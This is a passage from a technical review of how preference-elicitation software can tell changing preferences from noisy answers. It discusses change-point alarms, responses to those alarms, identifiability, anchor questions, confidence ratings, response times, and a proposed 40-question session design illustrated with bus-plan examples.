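The cumulative test also requires an estimate of the model's accuracy before the change. If the learner assumes 80 percent but the model is right only 70 percent of the time, the test gives a false alarm about every 55 answers instead of every 254. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) makes a similar point about a CUSUM test that assumes the utility function before the change is known. It suggests estimating that function from an initial stretch of data, assuming no change occurs during it. In an elicitation session, this would mean trusting the early answers, which are the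 most likely to change as the official learns.

Statisticians have used cumulative sum (CUSUM) tests to detect changes since the 1950s, but rarely on choices between two options. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) reports that Höhle applied CUSUM to logit and Bradley-Terry models in 2010 without proving any guarantees, and that little theory existed for such data.

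At the other extreme, an alarm can react to every answer. PEARL, the system by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, keeps a running average of errors that moves 70 percent of the way towards each new error. They prove that this average reaches at least half the new error level within one interaction of a change, but a single mistaken answer moves it just as fast.

### An alarm when a new objective starts to matter

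Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, look for a different sign of change. Their program, also based on BC-EMO, optimizes only some of the possible objectives, called the active ones. After each ranking, it identifies the objectives that seem to explain the order. If any of these isn't active, the program infers that the decision maker's preferences have changed.

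This method would detect the official starting to care about bus noise, which the software had been ignoring. It would not detect the official's weight on time rising from 0.5 to 0.6, because cost and time were both already active. It would also miss the official ceasing to care about one of them. It may also raise an alarm over a concern that the official had all along but that never affected the ranking of earlier plans.

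Five solutions are very few for judging which objectives matter. The largest problems had 20 objectives, of which the simulated decision maker cared about two. If the other 18 were independent of the ranking and of each other, there would be a 26 percent chance that the order of the five solutions on at least one of them exactly matched the decision maker's ranking or its reverse.

Shavarani and colleagues compared three ways of treating earlier rankings: keeping all of them, keeping only the latest, and discarding the old ones when the program detected a change. Each run had nine interactions with five solutions to rank in each, and preferences changed once, at the third interaction. The change ranged from none to a complete swap between objectives that mattered and objectives that did not. They repeated every configuration 40 times.

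Keeping only the latest ranking was consistently worst. Resetting when a change was detected gave the best final solutions, especially after severe changes. During the interactions, however, the gap between resetting and keeping everything was widest when preferences did not change. The paper's wording implies that keeping everything did better in that case, which would make sense if false alarms were discarding good answers.

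Using only the latest batch worked fairly well in Campigotto's test but badly in this one, partly because old rankings usually stayed valid for longer here. The preference changed once in nine interactions, compared with every three batches in Campigotto's test. A batch of five also gives a learner little information when there may be 20 objectives.

Neither paper describes random errors in the simulated answers. In the introduction, Campigotto promises a benchmark with inattentive and inconsistent decision makers, but the account of the drift test mentions only the five value functions. Shavarani and colleagues add what they call noise to objective values that are identical across all the solutions shown, to stop the program from treating a relevant objective as irrelevant. The decision maker's answers come from a utility function.

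Testing without answer errors makes forgetting old answers look less harmful than it is. When a simulated person is consistent, an old answer helps locate the utility function but isn't also needed to cancel out mistakes. The tests therefore show how well the programs recover from real changes, but not how often they would discard good answers from someone who sometimes clicks the wrong plan. Even if the tests included errors, reporting medians, as Campigotto does, would partly hide the damage, since a false alarm in one run out of five need not change the median.

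### Other detectors and tests with people

An earlier detector, described in *Detecting and Adapting to Change in User Preference* (Restificar, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2005), used questions about gambles to track a person's attitude to risk. It had two indicators of change. One detects conflicts between new answers and the range of risk attitudes the current model allows. The other infers the person's risk attitude from the answers using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can land far from its average. When either indicator passes a preset threshold, the program relearns the utility function. Relearning improved the program's performance on real patients' preferences that the researchers had altered to simulate a change.

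Chebyshev's inequality holds whatever the shape of the noise, but an alarm based on it is cautious. To guarantee at most 5 percent false alarms on the ten answers above, the alarm would have to go off only when the model got eight or more wrong. With a fixed preference, that would happen less than once in 10,000 batches, so the rule would also miss most real changes.

*Adapting to User Preference Changes in Interactive Recommendation* (Hariri, Mobasher and Burke, 2015) describes a system that detects sudden changes in how a user responds during a session and then bases its recommendations on the most recent preferences. The paper reports better results than existing methods that ignore such changes. The system receives a numerical reward for each item it recommends, and each reward gives more information than a choice between two plans.

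A program can also set aside some questions for checking whether preferences have changed. DETECT, an algorithm in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, alternates between normal learning and a checking phase in which it compares one option with each of the others several times. It restarts learning if the results have changed. With 30 bus plans and ten answers per comparison, each check would take 290 questions.

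Tests with people are rare. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) had participants choose magazine cover photos in four consecutive trials to look for learning effects. But it told them what balance of realism and vivid colour to aim for, so they had little reason to change their preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) collected seven preference surveys from each of 160 people and later asked them how much they thought their preferences had changed. Its data could help check whether a detector agrees with people's own reports of change, though across surveys rather than within one session.

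The most relevant recent test is *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), which studies AI assistants that remember a user's preferences. When a user contradicts a stored preference, the system can keep it, replace it, limit it to one context, add a new one, set the new claim aside until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. In simulated conversations, the system followed 83.5 percent of genuine changes and wrongly accepted 8.9 percent of apparent changes that were sarcasm, typing errors or weak evidence. A method that favoured recent statements followed slightly more genuine changes (85.7 percent) but accepted 41.2 percent of the false ones.

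Much of that improvement came from training on labelled examples of real and false changes. A simpler system with the same training followed 82.1 percent of real changes and accepted 12.4 percent of false ones. Elicitation software seldom has such labels, because nobody records why the decision maker's answer changed.

Hossain and colleagues then recruited 40 people, who used an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks and labelled the preferences it had extracted. They replayed these histories to each system. In comparisons of the resulting responses, their system came out 4.5 percentage points ahead of a method that replaces any preference that is contradicted. But when their system asked a question during the replay, it received an error-free answer drawn from the person's stored labels. The test therefore provides little evidence of how reliably people would answer such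 questions or how much they would mind them.

### Four responses to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to ask more questions before changing anything. False alarms happen when the model, by chance, predicts unusually few answers correctly in the latest batch. In the example with 80 percent accuracy, the model correctly predicts only 65 percent of answers, on average, in a batch that sets off a false alarm. A fresh batch doesn't have that bias. If the software asks ten more questions after an alarm and acts only if the model gets six or fewer right, false alarms that lead to action drop from 20 percent of comparisons to about 2.4 percent. If a real change has lowered accuracy to 50 percent, the software acts on it 64 percent of the time instead of 77 percent, and does so ten questions later.

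Discounting the old answers does less damage than discarding them after a false alarm, but recovery after a real change is slower. Suppose the software has asked only the A-or-B question, 50 times, when the official's weight on time rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected accuracy of predicting "A" falls from 73 to 31 percent, so BC-EMO's rule would leave the old answers with about 58 percent of their weight. The software would then need 36 new answers before the expected share for A fell below half, instead of 61 at full weight. PEARL's selective discounting would preserve more of the information the software has gathered.

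A reset allows the fastest recovery from a real change, but a reset after a false alarm keeps the misleading answers that triggered it. Suppose the official's preference doesn't change and they pick A over B 80 percent of the time. A majority of ten answers would favour B about 2 percent of the time, counting half of the ties. If the software resets after a false alarm and keeps only the batch that caused it, this rises to 9 percent.

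The software can limit the harm by storing the old answers instead of deleting them, and restoring them if they predict the next answers well. Shavarani and colleagues suggest keeping earlier preference data that agree with the current preferences. That would preserve useful evidence after a partial change, but it is risky when answers are noisy. If the official picks A six times in ten and the software keeps only the old answers that match the latest one, the remaining answers will all agree even though the official's choices were split almost evenly.

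The remaining option is to tell the decision maker about the conflict and ask whether something has changed. Under a condition given by Hossain and colleagues, a question is worthwhile when its cost plus the chance of a wrong reply is lower than the chance of being wrong without asking. In the opening example, the chance of being wrong without asking is 22 percent, because that is the chance that the weights had shifted, given the official's reversal. Asking A-or-B once more fails the condition, because the answer would suggest the wrong conclusion about 29 percent of the time. Asking the official directly whether something has changed could meet the condition, if the official can tell.

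A direct question can provide information that none of the other responses can, although the official may be unaware of a change or may give in to the software, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants seemed to. The official may explain that they were tired, in which case the software should distrust the new batch and keep the old ones. Or they may say that the latest plans run buses past a hospital at night, a concern that the software has no objective for. Ceyhan's ParetoChat, one of the newest interactive systems, does not systematically look for missing objectives of this kind either.

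## What the answers cannot reveal, and which extra questions help

The official's choices may fit several explanations equally well, so it can be worth asking directly what has changed. This is an identifiability problem. If two explanations give every possible set of answers the same probability, collecting more answers of the same kind cannot favour one over the other.

### Two officials who answer alike

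Suppose the software asks two officials the same four questions, once each. The first official has fixed weights of 0.5 on cost and time and a noise scale of 1. The second has a noise scale of 5, which makes their answers much less noisy, but puts more weight on cost with each question. Plan D costs 50 million euros and takes 36 minutes, plan E costs 42 million and takes 37, and plan F costs 43 million and takes 33.

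| Question | First official's cost weight | Second official's cost weight | Chance of picking A (both officials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 0.50 | 0.33 | 95% |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 73% |
| A or E | 0.50 | 0.58 | 38% |
| A or F | 0.50 | 0.66 | 12% |

The probabilities match because the second official's θ is five times as large and, at the cost weights in the table, their utility differences are a fifth as large. For the choice between A and B, the difference is 18wC − 8, which equals 1 at a cost weight of 0.5 and 0.2 at a cost weight of 0.456.

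If errors are independent, the two officials also have the same chance of giving any particular sequence of four answers. A thousand officials of each kind answering those questions would therefore produce the same totals, apart from random variation.

Repeating a question can distinguish the two officials. If the software asks A-or-E again straight after A-or-F, the first official picks A 38 percent of the time, as before. The second, whose cost weight is still about 0.66, now picks A 82 percent of the time. This works only if the second official's weight can't jump back to 0.58 between two questions. A learner therefore needs repeated questions and a limit on how fast preferences can change, such as the true-and-error model's assumption that preferences stay fixed within a block.

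### How much one reversal shows

Even with both, a single reversal is weak evidence. Suppose the official answers A and then B. The error rate is 0.1, the official is equally likely to prefer A or B at the start, and there is a 5 percent chance that the preference changed between the two answers.

If nothing changed, exactly one answer was an error, and this pair of answers has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the preference changed, either both answers were right (0.9²) or both were wrong (0.1²). The two starting preferences are equally likely, so the pair's probability is the average of these, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The pair is therefore about 4.6 times as likely if the preference changed, which raises the probability of a change from 5 to 19 percent.

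Repeating the question soon stops helping if the official keeps answering B. More B answers make it nearly certain that the official prefers B now, but they can't show that the official ever preferred A, because the first answer may have been the error. The ratio can therefore never exceed (1 − e)/e, which is 9 at this error rate.

| Answers | Ratio in favour of a change | Probability of a change |
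|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4.6 to 1 | 19% |
| A, B, B | 8.1 to 1 | 30% |
| A, B, B, B | 8.9 to 1 | 32% |
| A, then B without end | 9 to 1 | 32% |
| A, A, B, B | 40.5 to 1 | 68% |
| A, A, A, B, B, B | 364.5 to 1 | 95% |

A second A answer before the change raises the limit from 9 to 81, and a third raises it to 729. The software can always repeat a question after a reversal, but it can't go back to collect more earlier answers, so it has to repeat some questions before it has any reason to suspect a change.

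The result also depends heavily on the assumed prior chance of a change and the assumed error rate. With a prior chance of 20 percent, the single reversal would make a change slightly more likely than not (53 percent). With an error rate of 0.27, as on A-or-B at a noise scale of 1, even the answers A, A, B, B would put the probability of a change at only 16 percent. Passing 68 percent would take five A answers followed by five B answers.

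### When the software chooses questions from earlier answers

Most elicitation software chooses each question based on the answers so far. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) explain in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* that recommender systems show people the options they seem most likely to choose, while adaptive surveys often worsen the option a person has just chosen to see whether they will switch. In both cases, late questions differ systematically from early ones, so an apparent effect of time on the answers may be due to the different questions.

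Suppose the official has a fixed preference that a weighted sum can't represent: saving a minute is worth a million euros when a plan takes more than 35 minutes, but half a million when it takes less. The session starts with slow plans and, because the official keeps choosing faster ones, ends with plans that all take less than 35 minutes. A weighted sum fitted to the first half gives time a weight of 0.5, and one fitted to the second half gives it 0.33, so the official appears to care less about time as the session goes on. If slow and fast plans had come up in random order throughout, the weighted sum would have fitted both halves equally badly, with no apparent trend.

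Adaptive questioning can also bias estimates even when the model is right. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a popular survey method that chooses pairs of products the person should find almost equally attractive. They simulated 1,000 people with identical preferences for ten product features. After 20 adaptive questions each, the estimates were about 18 percent too high for the least important features and 11 percent too high for the most important.

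They call the cause a winner's curse. The software picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference, and that prediction is often small because of an error in an earlier answer, so the real difference tends to be larger. The bias disappeared when they drew fresh errors, so that the choice of question no longer depended on earlier ones. Their method used ratings of how much better one product was, so the size of the bias may be different for plain choices. But the same effect could set off an alarm that compares predictions with answers, even when preferences haven't changed.

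Liu and colleagues replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that the problem can be ignored if the analysis uses the full likelihood, meaning the probability of all the data under the model. Danaf and colleagues extended the argument to choices. The probability of a whole session is the product of the chance of each answer, given the question and the person's weights, and the chance of each question, given the earlier answers. The chance of each question doesn't depend on the weights once the earlier answers are known, so it doesn't affect the estimates. The software's decision to ask again after a reversal therefore doesn't invalidate the calculation above.

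This holds only if the first questions do not depend on the person's preferences and the analyst keeps every answer. If the analyst drops the early answers, the later questions still depend on them, and the calculation does not account for that dependence. Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia left out the initial ratings that their software used to choose questions.

A forgetting factor gradually drops early answers, so it may have the same problem, although Danaf and colleagues did not study that case. The risk is greatest for a learner that starts from other people's average weights. Suppose the official's first answers favoured speed, and the software has shown mostly fast plans since then. As those answers fade, a learner that returns to the average will underestimate how much the official values speed. A state-space model that keeps every answer and lets the weights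 change over time avoids this.

None of this solves the problem of the 35-minute threshold. The likelihood argument assumes the model is correct, but telling drift from noise requires finding out which model is correct.

### Separating drift variance from noise variance

The best forgetting factor depends on the ratio of the drift variance q to the noise variance r. A long series of answers can separate the two if the preference follows a random walk and the errors are independent. The difference between two measurements taken k questions apart has variance:

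2r + kq

Noise adds the same amount to the variance whatever the gap, while drift adds more as the gap grows. An analyst can therefore use another form of the gap test, which is to plot the variance against the gap. The line's height at a gap of zero gives r, and its slope gives q.

The method cannot, even in principle, distinguish preference change from noise if the weights are redrawn independently at every question. Such changes, like noise, add as much disagreement between answers to nearby questions as between answers to distant ones. The method makes the opposite mistake when errors persist from one question to the next. If an official misunderstands a column heading for ten questions, for example, the model will count the repeated error as movement in the weights.

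A short series of observations may make it impossible to estimate quantities that a long series would separate. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (2015), a paper on models of animal movement and population sizes, reports that even simple models with normally distributed errors can have this problem with 100 observations, and sometimes with 500.

An elicitation session is much shorter, and its answers are cruder. Near a tie, r is about 4 on the scale of θ times the utility difference. If each drift step has a standard deviation of 0.2 on that scale, q is 0.04, and a typical drift over 40 questions would take the official from a tie to picking one plan 78 percent of the time. Yet the variance of the difference between two answers rises only from 8.04 for neighbouring questions to 9.56 for the first and last.

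By a rough calculation, if the software asked the same question all 40 times and compared the two halves of the session, it would detect this drift about one time in five, or about half the time with 100 answers. The practical remedies are to repeat questions at short intervals, where nearly all the variation is noise, or to use a noise estimate from another source, such as other people's sessions.

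### Anchor questions and random order

An anchor question is one that the software repeats unchanged at planned points in the session, whatever the answers, while the other questions vary. This lets us compare answers to the same question from before and after a preference change. The comparison relies on the respondent not simply remembering and copying earlier answers, and it detects only changes that affect the trade-off in the anchor question.

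Two anchors can cover shifts in the cost weight in both directions. The preference for A over B reverses if the cost weight falls below 0.44. If plan G costs 44 million euros and takes 34 minutes, an official with equal weights prefers G to A, and that preference reverses if the cost weight rises above 0.6. At equal weights, both comparisons have a utility difference of 1, so they are equally noisy under the logistic rule.

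Random order keeps the content of the questions from changing systematically over time. But random questions reveal less, because many have predictable answers or concern plans the official would never choose. A workable compromise is to fix some questions in advance, shuffle them, and mix them with the adaptive ones. The fixed questions then show whether the weights changed, and the adaptive ones help find a good plan.

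### Questions with an obviously better option

Plan C is worse than plan A on both cost and time, so if the official picks C over A, neither drift nor any other change in the weights can be the cause. This question would even distinguish the two officials in the first table, since under the logistic rule the noisy one picks C 27 percent of the time and the other less than 1 percent.

When one plan is clearly worse, people choose it far less often than the logistic rule predicts. Answers to these questions therefore measure lapses of attention and understate the noise on hard comparisons. Three such questions are also too few for a precise estimate, because an official who chose the worse plan 20 percent of the time would still get all three right in about half of all sessions.

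Questions with a plainly worse option may help identify people whose other answers deserve less trust. In Adamo and Coricelli's experiment, 12 students were inconsistent about a plainly worse lottery when the repeats were spaced out. They averaged 3.6 reversals in that part but only 1.1 when the repeats came in a row, while the other students averaged 2.3 in both parts. Some of the gap between 3.6 and 2.3 is automatic, because the 12 were grouped by reversals they made in the spaced part. The drop to 1.1 is harder to explain that way, and suggests that many of their earlier reversals were slips that they avoided when the repetition was obvious.

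### Confidence ratings and direct questions

A confidence rating can show which answers are likely to be errors. Suppose the official marks two thirds of answers as "sure", with an error rate of 0.03, and the rest as "unsure", with an error rate of 0.25. The overall error rate is still about 0.1. The probability of a change rises from 19 to 46 percent if the official marked both A and B as "sure", and falls to 8 percent if both were "unsure".

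Asking people to rate their certainty assumes that they can judge it and that they use the scale the same way throughout. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested such ratings on data for training language models. People's ratings of how strongly they preferred a response were a useful training signal, but a weaker one than the level of agreement among several people, which isn't available with a single decision maker. Certainty ratings can also miss mistakes, because someone who misreads a number may still be perfectly confident.

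Asking the official whether anything has changed is more direct. Suppose the official would say yes after 80 percent of real changes and after 20 percent of slips. A yes would raise the probability of a change from 19 to 49 percent, and a no would lower it to 6 percent. Both rates are guesses, and the rate for slips could easily be higher, since none of the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's study called their inconsistency a mistake. The software should probably ask before showing any conflicting answers, so that the official has less reason to invent an explanation.

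### Response times

The software can record how long each answer takes without asking more questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) says that collecting this data takes almost no extra effort. People usually decide faster when they like one option much more than the other, so response time helps indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the point that choice frequencies alone do not show which option has the higher average utility, unless one assumes something about the shape of the noise. In one example, a person whose taste for risk varies from choice to choice is offered a sure payment of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time, but the gamble has a slightly higher average utility because the person's preference for it, when it occurs,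 can be strong.

Response times can expose such cases, because people answer quickly when one option strongly attracts them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that A has at least as high an average utility as B if, for every time limit, the person picks A within the limit at least as often as B. Suppose the official answers A-or-B 100 times and picks A 60 times. If 15 of the B answers but only 10 of the A answers took less than three seconds, the condition fails at that limit, and the 60-to-40 split doesn't prove that A's average utility is at least as high as B's. The proof assumes that larger utility differences produce faster answers, but it doesn't assume a particular formula relating the two. If the noise is symmetric, as in the logistic rule, the test always finds the right preference, given enough data.

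However, the theorem concerns average utility over many repetitions of one question, and its conclusion is the same whether the variation comes from imperfect perception or changing tastes. Response times used this way can therefore show which plan the official likes more on average, but not whether the official's preference changed. Comparing whole distributions of response times would also take far more repetitions than a session allows.

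Stronger assumptions extract more from each answer. In a drift-diffusion model, the person accumulates noisy evidence at a speed set by the utility difference and answers when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. (This "drift" is the build-up of evidence during one decision, not a change of preference.) *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system given only choices cannot adapt to every new person's preferences, and that adding response times removes the obstacle if people decide in this way. With limits at ½ and −½, the relationship is:

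utility difference = (P(A over B) − ½)/average response time

Choices in this model follow the logistic rule with a noise scale of 1. The average response time is 0.25 units when the plans tie, 0.23 when their utilities differ by 1, and 0.15 when they differ by 3. At a tie, individual times have a standard deviation of 0.20. One slow answer is therefore almost no evidence of whether the plans tie or differ by 1, even if the model is exactly right.

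Kaufmann and colleagues found that, with simulated response times, their method needed only 61 to 83 percent as much data as a standard one. But in real ratings of AI-written responses, the times mostly reflected the length of the text. Within a typical rater, response time had a correlation of only −0.08 with strength of preference, as judged by agreement among raters. The researchers suggest the link may be stronger in simpler tasks.

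Lottery choices are simpler, but when Adamo and Coricelli accounted for the difficulty of the question, response times did not predict reversals. Answers get faster with repetition, so unless the software also corrected for that, the official would seem to hold stronger preferences as the session went on. Two quick, opposite answers are modest evidence of a real change, but one of them could be a misclick.

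### A budget for 40 questions

A 40-question session could combine these sources as follows:

| Type of question | Number | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Two anchors (A-or-B and A-or-G), six times each | 12 | Each appears twice in every third of the session, about five questions apart |
| Fixed questions, asked once | 9 | Three in each third, in random order |
| Adaptive questions, asked once | 14 | Among the others, after the first six questions |
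| One plan better on both objectives | 3 | One in each third |
| Direct questions about a change | 2 | Halfway through and at the end |

The software would also record every response time and ask for a one-click confidence rating after each choice. The official would have 25 different questions about the plans instead of 40, because the other 15 would be ten repeats, three attention checks and two direct questions.

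Suppose the A-or-B anchor appears at questions 3, 8, 18, 23, 33 and 38. Assume an error rate of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance that the preference flips once between questions 3 and 38, with every point equally likely. If it flips between questions 8 and 18 and the official makes no errors, the answers are A, A, B, B, B, B, and the probability that a flip occurred rises to 58 percent. With errors at the assumed rate, that probability would exceed 50 percent in about two thirds of sessions with a flip between questions 8 and 18, and in 1.6 percent of sessions with no flip.

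Preference changes near the start or end of a session are almost impossible to detect. If the preference changes between questions 3 and 8, error-free answers afterwards raise the probability of a real change to only 8 percent. Noise makes changes similarly hard to detect. At an error rate of 0.27, the sequence A, A, B, B, B, B gives a 13 percent probability of a real change.

| Explanations to separate | Evidence in the session | Can it separate them? |
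|---|---|---|
| A slip or a lasting flip in the middle of the session | Anchor answers before and after | Often at an error rate of 0.1, rarely at 0.27 |
| A change over time or a change in the type of question | Anchors and fixed questions | Yes, if the change is large |
| Practice or fatigue | Close repeats in each third, attention checks | Only in extreme cases |
| New information or drift | Direct questions | Only if the official can say |
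| A settled preference or drift that has paused | None | No |
| Noise or moods that pass within a few questions | None | No |

Practice and fatigue are hard to detect because each third of the session contains only two close repeats. Even with all six, at an error rate of 0.1 there is a 30 percent chance that none of them reverses. The software should therefore take its starting estimate of the error rate from other people's sessions, and use the close repeats mainly to identify officials whose answers are much noisier than most.

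The last row matters less for choosing a plan, because a learner should average over passing moods just as it does over errors. A paused drift is a bigger problem, because the late answers look settled but the preference may move again after the session ends. No arrangement of the 40 questions can test for that, but repeating the anchors on another day would.
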